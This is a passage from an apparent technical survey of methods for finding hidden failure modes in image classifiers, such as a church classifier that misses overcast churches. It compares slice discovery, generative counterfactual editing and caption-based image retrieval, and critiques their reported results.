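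*FACTS*, by Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, first trains a new network on the same data with a heavy penalty on large weights. This deliberately makes the problem worse by pushing the network towards a simple rule such as "grey sky means no church". The method uses the penalty strength that spreads the network's confidence most widely within each class, since a network that relies on the sky should classify churches under clear skies with high confidence and get overcast ones badly wrong. It then fits a separate mixture model to each class, using CLIP vectors and the new network's scores for every class.

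Deliberately biasing a network can greatly widen the accuracy gap between groups of training images. In one experiment, an ordinary network fitted nearly all of its training images, so its accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points higher on images that followed the correlation than on images that broke it. For the deliberately biased network, the gap was 23 points. An auditor could therefore use such a network to look for overcast churches among the training photographs, even if the client's own classifier makes no mistakes on those photographs. But the groups found this way are failures of the biased network, so the auditor still has to check whether the client's classifier fails on them too.

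### Putting a name to the group

A person may recognise a group's theme by looking at its ten most typical images. Several methods also suggest phrases to describe the group. Domino averages the CLIP vectors in the group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose vector best matches the remainder. Jain and colleagues instead subtract the vector for a short caption, such as "a photo of a church", from the vector for a longer one, such as "a photo of a church under a grey sky", and measure how closely the difference aligns with the direction of the errors. Both methods choose from a list of phrases prepared in advance, so they can't suggest grey skies unless the list mentions them.

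Bias-to-Text, from *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, does without a fixed list. A captioning model describes each misclassified image, and a second program extracts the words that recur. To weed out words that describe the whole class, the method scores each keyword $a$ as

$$s(a)=\text{sim}(a,D_{\text{wrong}})-\text{sim}(a,D_{\text{correct}})$$

where sim is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between the keyword and the images that the classifier got wrong or right. For waterbirds on land backgrounds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "forest" 2.27, while "bird" scored −0.17. Higher scores went with lower accuracy on the matching images, with a correlation of −0.95 across the waterbird keywords.

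The method also found associations that nobody had planted. In ImageNet, it found the keyword "flower" for images of ants that a classifier had labeled as bees, and "interior" for images of monasteries that the classifier had labeled as arched ceilings. In the church case, if captions again mention only one in five grey skies, about five of the 44 captions for missed churches will mention a grey sky, and the keyword program may not pick it out.

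If the auditor suspects a background feature and can score it, a spuriosity ranking is simpler. The auditor sorts the images of a class by how strongly the feature is present and compares accuracy at the two ends. If the scores measured cloud perfectly, the classifier would get 50% of the 50 greyest churches right. Among the 100 greyest, its accuracy would be 74%, because half of them would have clear skies. The auditor can therefore underestimate a failure by including too many images in the group at one end.

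### How often the methods find a known failure

Researchers test these methods on classifiers with known weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from portraits, everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, a subgroup made up 1% to 10% of a class. In others, the label correlated with another feature at a strength between 0.2 and 0.8, or a subgroup had many wrong labels. The church collection fits the first two descriptions, because 5% of its church photographs have overcast skies and the correlation between "church" and "overcast" is −0.50.

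Domino found the true group in 36% of the cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. An auditor who relied on Domino alone would therefore still miss most of the planted failures. For natural images, its first-choice phrase was the group's exact name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure, which is respectable for a choice among thousands of phrases.

Jain and colleagues report a higher naming rate on an easier task. They removed many training images of one subtype from each of twenty broad classes, such as beavers from aquatic mammals. The top caption named the right subtype in 80% of the classes, but there were only five captions to choose from. The test still shows that the method can detect a shortage of examples even when no spurious feature is involved.

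FACTS has the most relevant comparison for scene conditions. It used six classes and six contexts from NICO++, including dim light, autumn and water, and linked each class to one context. The other 30 combinations of class and context broke this pattern. The table gives precision at 10, with the strength of the link in brackets for NICO++.

| Image collection | FACTS | Domino | Latent directions |
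|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ (95%) | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| NICO++ (90%) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| NICO++ (75%) | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Waterbirds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

All three methods do well when each class has at most one group that breaks the pattern. With five such groups per class, the latent-direction method can return only one, and Domino does little better. Much of FACTS's advantage comes from using the biased network's full set of scores. When Yenamandra and colleagues replaced these with just the predicted label, precision at the strongest link fell from 0.62 to 0.38.

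A discovered group can also score well on its top ten images while missing most of the true group. At the strongest link, if each method returned as many images as the true group contained, FACTS would recover 34% of the true group on average and Domino 15%. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains why most papers still report precision. A method may split one true group into several or merge two, and recall then depends on how the researchers match the discovered groups to the true ones.

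*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) addresses this matching problem by letting several discovered groups count together towards one true group. If a method returns "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" separately, a user can still conclude that the classifier fails on zebras. The discovery rate is the share of true failure groups that the results cover. The researchers generated simple pictures of shapes and trained networks to say whether a square was present. They mislabelled chosen types of picture so that each network failed on one to three known groups. They then repeated this with photographs from MS-COCO, using a more lenient standard for counting a group as found.

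| Method | Discovery rate, generated shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, compresses the classifier's representation to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence and looks for clusters. Barlow uses a decision tree. All four methods did worse when a network had more failure groups, and they often merged several groups into one. Most also did worse on narrowly defined groups, which contain fewer images. A group such as overcast churches combines a class with a condition, so it is more like the narrow group "elephants with people" than the broad group "zebras".

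These tests may overstate how well the methods work. In the generated pictures, the networks misclassified almost every image inside a failure group and almost none outside it, whereas the church classifier still recognises half of the overcast churches. The researchers also created the failures with wrong labels rather than missing conditions, and they say it is an open question whether naturally occurring failures behave the same way.

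More recent comparisons have not settled which method is best. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compared methods on a public benchmark with 886 test cases. Its own method, which favours compact groups, usually came first, followed by Domino, Spotlight and, in last place, PlaneSpot, which had come first in its own authors' tests. Researchers' comparisons tend to rank their own new method first, which is a reason to try more than one.

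The same method can also get very different scores on the same dataset. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Domino's precision at 10 on Waterbirds was 0.53 for an ordinary network, compared with 1.0 in the FACTS paper. Spotlight scored 0.05. In the official validation set, the link between birds and backgrounds doesn't hold, so there are plenty of waterbirds on land. Konforti and colleagues instead drew their validation images from the training set, where such birds are scarce. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference, and other details of the experiments may have contributed. The lower figure is probably the better guide for auditors, because their held-out photographs usually resemble the training set.

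Domino's full groups were much less pure than their top ten images. On average, only 5% of the images in its best-matching groups belonged to the true group. Domino did better on MetaShift, a collection of real photographs with mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs, where its precision at 10 was 0.75. Konforti and colleagues report higher scores for their own method, including 0.78 to 0.83 on Waterbirds, but it requires a classifier trained to first predict labelled properties of the image. In Waterbirds, these properties included the background, which the church auditor has no labels for.

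Their method shows that a scene condition may explain only part of a failure. The network classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In one group of the landbirds on water that it misclassified, it had also wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized, and most medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. Similarly, a classifier might miss churches under overcast skies mainly when they have short towers.

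Whichever method the auditor uses, accuracy within a discovered group is a bad estimate of accuracy on all images with that condition. The software looks for errors, so it may return the 25 overcast churches that the classifier missed and leave out the 25 it recognised. Accuracy in that group would be 0%, but accuracy on all overcast churches is 50%. The auditor should use the group to form a hypothesis about cloud, then label the sky in a fresh set of photographs and measure accuracy on all the overcast churches in it.

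### When the pool contains no failures

All these methods need images on which the classifier fails. If none of the 1,000 test images of churches has an overcast sky, there are no mistakes on overcast churches to cluster. Spotlight still returns a region and Domino still returns groups, as they always do, so the auditor might get a convincing set of churches behind scaffolding and no sign that the test set lacked overcast images. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give practitioners a false sense of security.

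Very small numbers are nearly as bad. The earlier example's test set of 300 photographs contained only seven or eight churches under overcast skies. The classifier would miss about four of them, which is too few for even a perfect method to fill a top-ten list.

An auditor can enlarge the pool with more photographs, but has to add them before searching for groups of failures. If the original images include no overcast church, a direction of errors found from them would point towards cloud only by chance. Jain and colleagues added images after the search, to improve a classifier. They found their direction from failures in the validation set, then used it to pick training images from a larger collection that also had class labels. This raised accuracy on rare subtypes more than adding random images did.

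Unlabelled photographs also lack the class labels that most of these methods need to identify mistakes. The classifier's confidence can be measured without labels, but it may be low for many reasons, and a classifier that depends heavily on the sky could misclassify a church photographed on an overcast day with high confidence.

An auditor who collects images by searching the web for "church" would still have to check the classifier's apparent mistakes by hand, because some of the results won't show churches. Suppose the auditor downloads 5,000 images, 5% of them show something else, and 1% of the churches are under overcast skies. The classifier would miss about 24 of the roughly 48 overcast churches. It would also correctly answer "other" for most of the 250 images without a church, but the auditor's software would count those answers as missed churches too. These wrongly labelled images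 would outnumber the missed overcast churches by about ten to one. Searching for "church under a grey sky" would find more overcast churches, but the auditor would have to think of the weather first.

Photographs from the place where people will use the classifier are much more useful. If 80% of the churches in a client's winter photographs are under overcast skies, the auditor needs only about 63 church photographs to get 50 overcast ones, compared with 5,000 at the web collection's rate of 1%. Labeling the 63 would still take someone perhaps an hour. If the client has no winter photographs, the auditor can wait until November to collect some or try to make them with an image generator.

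## Generating the missing condition with an image model

An auditor who has no photographs of overcast churches can take a photograph of a church under a clear sky, use an image generator to make the sky overcast, and run the classifier on both versions. Nobody has to label the weather, because the auditor chose it. If only the sky differs, any difference between the two answers is due to the sky. In the running example, a church with shape evidence of +2.0 should get a probability of 0.93 in the original picture and 0.42 in the edited one.

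Many methods make these edits in the generator's latent space. A generator such as StyleGAN turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. Moving the vector in a fixed direction often changes one recognisable property, such as the age of a face or, less reliably, the weather. The auditor then looks for a direction that changes the classifier's answer while the building in the image remains a church.

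### When the auditor names the condition

ZOOM, the system in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, starts from phrases that the auditor supplies. To find the direction for "overcast sky", it takes CLIP's vector for "a church with an overcast sky", subtracts the vector for "a church", and translates the difference into StyleGAN's latent space. An edit can combine several conditions:

$$\hat x=G\left(s+\sum_i w_i\frac{\Delta s_i}{\lVert\Delta s_i\rVert}\right)$$

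Here $G$ is the generator, $s$ is the latent vector of the original image, $\Delta s_i$ is the direction for condition $i$, and $w_i$ is the strength of the edit. A negative strength removes the condition. ZOOM adjusts the strengths to push the classifier towards the opposite prediction, within a limit that stops the image from degrading. One penalty preserves the overall structure of the image. Another keeps CLIP's classification of the image unchanged, because otherwise the easiest way to change a church classifier's prediction to "other" would be to remove the church.

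ZOOM then edits one condition at a time and records the average change in the classifier's probability:

$$h_i=E\,\lvert f(x)-f(\hat x_i)\rvert$$

In the church example, $h$ for an overcast sky is 0.51 if every building has shape evidence of +2.0, but only 0.003 if every building has +8.0. The sky shifts the log-odds by 2.94 in both cases. An auditor who tests only on churches with strong shape evidence could therefore conclude that the sky hardly matters. Comparing log-odds would avoid this mistake. ZOOM also normalises the scores before plotting them, so one condition can have the tallest bar even if the classifier barely responds to any condition.

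The paper's supplement shows a church classifier in a figure, but it names no condition and gives no numbers, so it is not evidence about overcast skies.

### Searching without a list of conditions

In *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, Li and Xu let the classifier's answers determine the direction. Their software generates a row of images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ along a candidate direction and adjusts the direction to minimise

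$$\mathcal L_V=-\log\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\lvert P(x_{i+1})-P(x_i)\rvert$$

where $P$ is the classifier's probability for the class. The loss is low when the probability changes a lot from one image to the next. A penalty steers the search away from the direction that changes the class itself and from any biases the auditor already knows about. A person then looks at the row and names what changes.

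For scene classifiers, Li and Xu used generators that each produce only one kind of scene, so they dropped the penalty. They tested a classifier trained on Places365, a large collection of scene photographs. For the class "tower", the search found a direction that changed whether the building was the Eiffel Tower, and the classifier favoured the Eiffel Tower. Other searches found the layout of conference rooms and the number of beds in bedrooms. A person might not think to test these attributes, but the paper does not measure how many photographs the classifier gets wrong because of them.

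Their controlled tests are less encouraging than the examples. In 480 experiments with pictures of toys and simple shapes, they trained classifiers on data in which a second attribute matched the label 90% of the time. They compared the direction that the search found with the attribute's true direction, using the absolute cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.23 for toys and 0.17 for shapes, both below the average of about 0.26 expected for random directions in the ten-dimensional latent spaces.

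The method did avoid the class direction, with average cosines of 0.10 and 0.13, which is why it beat its competitors on average in the paper's main score (the difference between the two cosines). On portraits, its cosine with the reference direction was 0.06 on CelebA and 0.17 on another collection. A random direction in that 512-dimensional latent space would average about 0.04, so the method did better than chance, but the directions it found were still far from parallel to the reference.

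Unsupervised Model Diagnosis, or UMO, adds an automatic way to name the change. Wang and colleagues search for an edit $\Delta s$ that minimises

$$T+10\,C+100\,M+\lVert\Delta s\rVert_1$$

where $T$, $C$ and $M$ are the target, CLIP and SSIM terms in the table below. For a classifier with two classes, the target term is the cross-entropy between the answer on the edited image and the opposite of the original answer. To show what each term does, the researchers took a gender classifier that they had made dependent on smiling and a portrait that it classified as male. The full method changed the answer by removing the smile. They then left out one term at a time.

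| Term | What it penalises | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An answer close to the original one | Hardly any change to the picture |
| CLIP | A change of class, according to CLIP | The person's apparent gender changed |
| SSIM | Changes in the structure of the image | The contrast changed |
| $\lVert\Delta s\rVert_1$ | Large edits | Unnecessary changes around the eyes |

The SSIM term could be a problem for an audit of weather. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small parts of two images. An overcast sky changes the brightness and contrast of most of the picture, so the search may produce a smaller change instead, such as a different door. But the penalty does not rule out lighting changes. When Wang and colleagues ran four searches together on a gender classifier, one edit increased the exposure and another raised the contrast and changed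 the skin tone. The other two added and removed smiles.

UMO searches for several edits at once because a classifier may depend on more than one scene condition. For each new image, it finds the edit that most affects the classifier and improves only that one. In an audit of a church classifier, one edit might come to change mainly the cloud and another mainly the scaffolding.

To put a name to an edit, UMO subtracts one caption's vector from another's, as Jain and colleagues did, and compares the result with the change in the picture. If $v$ is CLIP's vector for an image or a text, the score of phrase $a$ is

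$$S(a)=E\,\langle v(\hat x)-v(x),\;v(t_a)-v(t)\rangle$$

where $t$ might be "an image of a church" and $t_a$ "an image of a church, overcast sky". The phrases can come from a dictionary, but in the experiments a language model proposed them. After choosing the best phrase, UMO lowers the scores of phrases that mean nearly the same thing. Without this step, its five best descriptions of an edit that added lipstick were "lipstick", "full lips", "lip gloss", "wide lips" and "bleeding lips".

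UMO can show a change that is missing from its list of phrases, since the search for an edit doesn't use the list. If no phrase mentions cloud, the edited pictures could still have grey skies, which a person could notice. The printed diagnosis would name a different change, so an auditor should always look at the pictures.

### Results on classifiers with known biases

Wang and colleagues planted biases in three portrait classifiers and checked whether UMO found them. For the gender classifier, they used 10,000 images of smiling men, 10,000 of unsmiling women, and 100 per class that broke the pattern. They similarly made an eyeglasses classifier depend on lipstick and an age classifier depend on bangs. UMO analysed 1,000 pairs of original and edited images. It ranked "smiling" first for the gender classifier and "lipstick" first for the eyeglasses classifier, both by a wide margin, but it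 ranked "brown hair" above "bangs" for the age classifier.

The researchers then found that 85.82% of the brown-haired people in CelebA have the label "young", and concluded that UMO had found a real bias that they hadn't planted. They may well be right, but 85.82% is hard to interpret without the share of all people in CelebA who have that label. The figure also describes the whole of CelebA, while the researchers trained the classifier on a subset they had selected.

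These were strong biases. Only 1% of the images in each class were exceptions to the link between gender and smiling, so the correlation (φ) was 0.98, compared with −0.50 for churches and overcast skies. A church classifier may depend on the sky much less than the gender classifier depended on smiles, and the tests do not show how weak a bias UMO can detect.

They also ran UMO on classifiers trained on all of CelebA and counted how often the ten best-matching attributes occurred in each class. They describe all ten as unevenly distributed, but straight hair, narrow eyes and black hair were about as common among images labelled male as among those labelled female. The researchers included these three because most men lacked them. An attribute that is equally common in both classes gives no information about the label, so these three findings need another explanation.

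UMO's only result on outdoor conditions comes from a public segmentation model, which marks the parts of a picture that show a car. The phrases that best matched the harmful edits were "dirt road" (0.085), "potholes/roadworks" (0.079) and "snow-covered road" (0.065). These scores measure how well a phrase describes an edit, not how many cars the model would miss in snow, and no one counted the snowy roads in the model's training images. A team could still reasonably collect snowy photographs based on these results.

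Wang and colleagues also used the edited images to retrain two classifiers, repeating the search after each retraining step to keep finding new weaknesses. Before retraining, a search of 100 steps changed the age classifier's answer on every test image. Afterwards, it left the answer unchanged on 96% of them. For a classifier of big lips, the share of unchanged answers rose from 0% to 98%. Accuracy on ordinary portraits barely changed, from 86.7% to 86.2% for age and from 70.00% to 69.97% for lips. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because UMO supplied both the training images and the test. A better test would use real photographs that break the correlation.

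*Plausible Counterfactuals* (Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that is closer to the church case, because it created a gap by leaving images out. It audited a gender classifier with a generator that can change thirteen labelled attributes of a face. The search balanced keeping the picture realistic, changing the classifier's answer and making only a small edit. It used only the classifier's outputs, whereas ZOOM and UMO need access to the classifier's internal workings to calculate how to improve an edit. An auditor could therefore use such a search even if a supplier refused to hand over the model.

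When the classifier was trained on all the images, the search repeatedly gave men blond hair to get the answer "female" and gave women darker hair to get "male". Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser then removed every blonde woman from the training set and trained a new classifier. Edits to a man's portrait could now lower the probability of "male" without making his hair blond. Edits to a woman's portrait changed her fringe and age, though hair colour still seemed to matter somewhat. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser take this as a sign that the new classifier relied less on hair colour.

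The log-odds calculation suggests that removing blonde women from the training set could instead have reversed the original bias. Every blond person left was a man, so an ideal classifier would treat blond hair as very strong evidence for "male". In the same way, if no church photograph shows cloud, every overcast building in the training set is something other than a church. The researchers could have checked for a reversal by editing images of women to give them blond hair and recording how often the answer changed to "male". They published edits of only two portraits and no overall numbers, so the experiment does not show whether the omission weakened the original bias or reversed it.

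### Describing the whole scene in words

Text-to-image models can generate pictures of a missing condition from a written description. According to Wang and colleagues, a system called LANCE fine-tunes a language model to alter these descriptions. A simpler approach is to fill in a template.

Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, used generated images to test a classifier that tells dogs from everything else. Their template combines four kinds of weather, seven places, day or night, eight colours of dog and three viewpoints. They removed impossible combinations, such as sunshine at night, which left 1,032 of the 1,344. They then generated images for each remaining combination with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and measured the classifier's accuracy on each.

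The classifier was more than 99% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on generated pictures of a white dog, seen from the side on a beach by day, was 98% in sunshine, 94% in snow and 86% in rain. It was 66% for a blue dog seen from behind in foggy mountains at night. The result for blue dogs matters little in practice, but the difference between sunshine and rain would matter if the rain caused it.

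Testing all 1,032 combinations took about 200 hours on a graphics processor. To find the 103 combinations with the lowest accuracy in fewer tests, Le Coz and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the accuracy of the remaining combinations from the results so far and uses those predictions to choose the next one to test. This found all 103 after about 300 tests, whereas random selection would have found about 30 in the same number.

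A church audit may not need the search, because five kinds of weather, four seasons and three times of day make only 60 combinations, which would take about 12 hours at the same rate. The search becomes useful when the auditor also wants to vary the region, viewpoint and building style.

These pictures were generated separately, so the dog in the rain is a different dog from the one in the sun. The auditor has to compare average accuracies over many images, and anything else that differs between the two groups can affect the result. Some of the dogs on beaches wore sunglasses and some of those in the rain had umbrellas, so the umbrellas may account for part of the drop in accuracy from 98% to 86%.

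### Editing one concept at a time

More recent work tries to prevent a change in one property from bringing others with it. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, start with the vector $z$ that a general-purpose image model such as CLIP gives a picture. A dictionary of directions, which can come from a sparse autoencoder like ConceptScope's, breaks the vector down into concepts. To edit concept $k$, the method changes its strength from $c_k$ to $c_k'$ and leaves the other strengths alone:

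$$z'=z+(c_k'-c_k)\,v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the direction of the concept. An image generator draws the result, using extra information from the original picture to preserve its layout and texture. The new strength $c_k'$ is the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation images, so that the edit doesn't go beyond what real photographs contain. No step-by-step search is necessary. On portraits the method produced about 14 edited images per second, while the strongest competing method took around 50 seconds for one.

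To find which of several thousand concepts a classifier uses, the method first fits a linear approximation to the classifier and keeps the few concepts used in that approximation. It then edits images to change each of these concepts and runs the real classifier on the edited images. An edit counts only if the classifier's answer changes and the general-purpose model confirms that the intended concept changed in the right direction.

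Bender and colleagues tested this procedure on a classifier they had made to rely on water jets when telling fireboats from lifeboats. The approximation predicted that the water-jet concept would change 444 answers. When the researchers generated the pictures, the concept changed 109 answers, and 92 of those edits passed both checks, which ranked water jets first. A concept automatically labeled "hertfordshire" had the second-highest prediction, 309, but only four of its edits passed, so an auditor relying on the predictions alone might have spent a long time investigating it.

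The procedure also found a new dependence in a classifier with no planted bias, which separates freight cars from passenger cars. A concept labelled "tracks" ranked second, with 40 confirmed edits, ahead of graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had already linked to freight cars. The edited pictures showed that the concept was a view along a receding railway line, often with no car left in it, and the classifier labelled the empty line "freight car". But in real photographs with tracks, the classifier misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars, so a dependence that is easy to demonstrate in edited images may cause few errors in practice.

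A test on NICO++ is closer to the church problem. A classifier had learned to tell crocodiles from lizards in photographs where the surroundings predicted the animal. Of the five highest-ranked edits, two changed the animal and three changed the surroundings, in some cases replacing the rocks behind an unchanged lizard with grass. Retraining on edits that changed only the surroundings raised average accuracy across the combinations of animal and surroundings from 57% to 64%.

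### When the generator has the same gap

A generator trained on images of sunny churches may be unable to produce overcast ones. A search for skies that cause errors would then find nothing, and the auditor could wrongly pass the classifier. If only 20% of the edited images turned overcast and the rest kept their clear skies, the average drop in the probability of "church" would be about 0.10 instead of 0.51.

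The limit that Bender and colleagues place on their edits has the same weakness. If no validation image in any class shows an overcast sky, the strongest permitted "overcast" edit can make a sky only as grey as the greyest one in the set. The method works better when only one class lacks overcast images, because photographs of warehouses under overcast skies extend the permitted range for churches too. General text-to-image models are a better choice than a generator trained on the client's own photographs, because they have learned from far more varied pictures and have probably seen plenty of churches in bad weather.

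Editing the sky may also change other features of the picture. Suppose a classifier ignores the sky and gives a church a probability of 0.88 based on its shape. If the edit also blurs the steeple and lowers the shape evidence from +2.0 to −0.3, the probability falls to 0.43. The classifier that depends on the sky falls to 0.42 after a perfect edit, so the auditor could not tell from the scores which classifier depends on the sky.

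Some of these other changes belong in a realistic picture, because real cloud softens shadows and dulls the stone. To test whether the classifier uses the sky, an auditor should change only the sky, even if the brightly lit walls then look wrong against the grey. To estimate how the classifier will do in November, the auditor should also change the light on the building.

One way to address these worries is to check whether several generators agree. Wang and colleagues ran UMO on a classifier of cats and dogs with StyleGAN and with a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. The same six of the 88 attributes ranked highest with both generators, whereas two random sets of six would share fewer than one on average. ZOOM also identified four of the six (eye colour, vertical pupils, dark fur and pointed ears).

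The agreement between the two generators suggests that the results are not peculiar to one of them. But vertical pupils and pointed ears are part of what makes an animal look like a cat, so a classifier ought to respond to them. UMO also used the same CLIP model and list of attributes with both generators, so any bias in those would affect both results. Similarly, two generators trained on sunny photographs would probably both produce churches with blue skies. UMO averages the scores from its generators, which can hide differences between them, so an auditor should examine each generator's results separately. Wang and colleagues report that the diffusion model's edits suffered because its latent space could not express every change.

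Li and Xu tested the effect of a biased generator. They trained generators on toy pictures with the same 90% skew as the classifier's training data and repeated their search. The directions they found had an average cosine of 0.24 with the true direction, compared with 0.23 for generators trained on balanced data, and they concluded that their method still works. The test is weak evidence of how much a biased generator matters, because a random direction would do as well on this measure. The skewed data also contained every combination, with one image in ten breaking the pattern, whereas a church collection may have no overcast churches.

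Another safeguard is to check that the object is still present after the edit. UMO and ZOOM do this with CLIP during the search. Le Coz and colleagues do it after generation. They compare each picture with the descriptions of all 1,032 combinations and keep it only if its own description fits best. This removes pictures that clearly don't match the request, but it would not remove the ones with umbrellas. A picture with an umbrella may even match "it is raining" better than one with only wet fur. If CLIP associates churches with blue skies, the check could also reject good pictures of churches under overcast skies.

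An edit can reliably change a classifier's answer without showing anything a person would recognise. In Bender and colleagues' tests on portraits of people with blond and dark hair, the strongest competing method scored 96.5% on a measure of how often edits change the answer, compared with 58.9% for their own method. But the competing method often changed the answer by painting masks and textures onto the faces. Retraining classifiers on its edited images removed 23% of the remaining error, compared with 36% for images from Bender and colleagues' method. They acknowledge that their automatic quality measures cannot distinguish a meaningful edit from a pattern that happens to fool several classifiers, and they propose a blinded study with human judges.

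Li and Xu showed ten people rows of edited images and asked them to name what changed. In one experiment with faces, 68% of the answers were baldness or hair length, so people often agreed on what they saw. However, anyone who noticed several changes had to name only the most obvious one, so the answers can't be used to measure how often an edit changed something else. The same direction could also have different effects on different pictures, making men balder but altering the length of women's hair. A direction for "bad weather" might similarly add clouds to a picture of one church and snow to a picture of another.

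This makes it risky to approve a direction after looking at a few examples. Bender and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which edits to use for retraining. When a separate, unbiased classifier checked each portrait edit, retraining removed 32.7% of the remaining error. When a person judged the whole direction from a collage of examples, retraining removed 20.9%. On simple generated squares, where the edits were cleaner, judging the whole direction at once worked just as well.

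An auditor of the church classifier should therefore have reviewers check individual pairs before anyone looks at the classifier's answers. The reviewers judge whether the building is still the same church, whether the sky is now overcast, and whether anything else has changed. If they find no fault in 100 randomly chosen pairs, the share of faulty pairs is probably below about 3%, and the auditor can apply a paired statistical test to the classifier's answers. If they reject most of the pairs because of the sky, the auditor has learned only that the generator is bad at drawing overcast churches, and will need a different generator or real photographs taken on overcast days.

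## Proposing conditions in words and testing them

The web probably has many photographs of churches on overcast days, and an auditor can look for them by searching for a caption. A language model can write the captions and suggest which conditions to search for. Such an audit can start with just the classifier and a description of its task, so it suits someone who has downloaded a model but has neither its training data nor any labelled images.

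### From a task description to a score

*Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà et al., 2025) automates the whole process. The user describes the task in a sentence or two and lists the classes. For each class, a language model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) proposes attributes that might affect the classifier and the values each can take. The model then writes a caption for every combination of class and value.

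For each caption, the software collects 20 images, either through the search engine Bing or from CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images, where it picks the images whose CLIP vectors best match the caption. The caption supplies both the class label and the condition label, so nobody has to annotate anything. Finally, the software runs the classifier on the images and gives each value $b_j$ of an attribute a bias score:

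$$\phi_{y,j}=A_y(b_j)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}A_y(b_k)$$

Here $A_y(b_j)$ is the classifier's accuracy on images of class $y$ with the value $b_j$, and $n$ is the number of values. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the classifier does worse under that condition than under the others.

For the church classifier, the language model might propose "sky" as an attribute, with the values "clear", "overcast" and "sunset". The captions would be "a photo of a church under a clear sky" and so on. Suppose the classifier recognises 98% of churches under clear skies and 50% under overcast ones, as before, and 90% at sunset.

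| Sky | Accuracy on churches | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | +0.28 |
| Overcast | 50% | −0.44 |
| Sunset | 90% | +0.16 |

The classifier does worse at sunset than under a clear sky, but sunset still gets a positive score because the overcast result lowers the average of the other two conditions. If the language model had proposed only "clear" and "sunset", the score for sunset would be −0.08. An auditor should therefore read the accuracies as well as the scores.

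Repeating the test on other buildings also helps, because higher accuracy on overcast warehouses would suggest a gap in one class.

### How much the method finds

Guimard and colleagues tested their method on a face-attribute classifier and four ImageNet classifiers. They used the attribute labels in CelebA and the sixteen factors in ImageNet-X to establish which biases each classifier had. An attribute counted as a bias if the classifier's accuracy on a class differed by more than five percentage points between images with and without it. They compared their method with Bias-to-Text, which draws keywords from misclassified images and so needs class labels. The table shows the percentage of these biases that each method found.

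| Test and method | Found, right direction | Found, wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: Bias-to-Text | 4.5 | 3.1 | 92.3 |
| CelebA: Classifier-to-Bias, Bing | 12.3 | 6.9 | 80.8 |
| CelebA: Classifier-to-Bias, CC12M | 10.8 | 7.8 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet-X, ResNet-50: Bias-to-Text | 2.4 | 2.2 | 95.4 |
| ImageNet-X, ResNet-50: Classifier-to-Bias, Bing | 7.8 | 8.5 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet-X, ResNet-50: Classifier-to-Bias, CC12M | 11.2 | 11.3 | 77.5 |

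The new method found more of the known biases without using labels, but it still missed about four in five. On ImageNet-X, when it flagged a condition, it was about as likely to be wrong as right about whether the classifier did better or worse under that condition. Guimard and colleagues blame noisy retrieval and the open-ended proposals. The reference answers may also be unreliable, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class and some factors apply to just a few of them.

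Small samples are another likely cause. With 20 images per caption, one image changes the accuracy by five percentage points, which is as large as the threshold for reporting a bias. If a classifier were really 90% accurate under two different skies, chance would produce a difference of at least one image in about 79% of tests. Twenty images are enough to notice a fall from 98% to 50%, but an auditor would need nearly 700 per condition to have a good chance of telling 90% from 85%.

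Chance differences may therefore account for some of the method's apparent discoveries. According to the supplement to *Classifier-to-Bias*, about 82% of the biases it reported on ImageNet had no counterpart in the annotations. The researchers count these as new biases and say they confirmed some by inspection and with a second model. In the example closest to a scene condition, a ResNet-50 recognised minibuses better by day than at night. Other findings were plainly not biases. For example, the language model proposed "lighthouse absent" as a condition for the class "lighthouse", and the classifier did badly on pictures without one.

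### When the retrieved images are wrong

The scores are reliable only if the captions correctly describe the retrieved images. Guimard and colleagues checked this with LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. For the ImageNet classes, 89% of Bing's images showed the right object, 49% showed the right condition and 43% showed both. With CC12M, 38% showed both. These figures are rough because LLaVA-1.5 was poor at identifying conditions. In a separate test on the ImageNet-X factors, it was right only 39% of the time and usually reported absent factors as present.

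Images with the wrong condition tend to hide a dependence. As with the spuriosity ranking, if half of the skies in a set of "overcast" churches were clear, the measured accuracy would be 74% instead of 50%. Images with the wrong object can make a classifier seem to depend on a condition when it doesn't. Suppose a classifier never makes a mistake, and churches appear in 95% of the "clear" images but only 70% of the "overcast" ones. The software counts the classifier's correct rejections of the other images as errors, so its accuracy appears to be 25 percentage points lower under overcast skies. An auditor can prevent both problems by looking through the images, which takes a few minutes for 60 pictures of churches.

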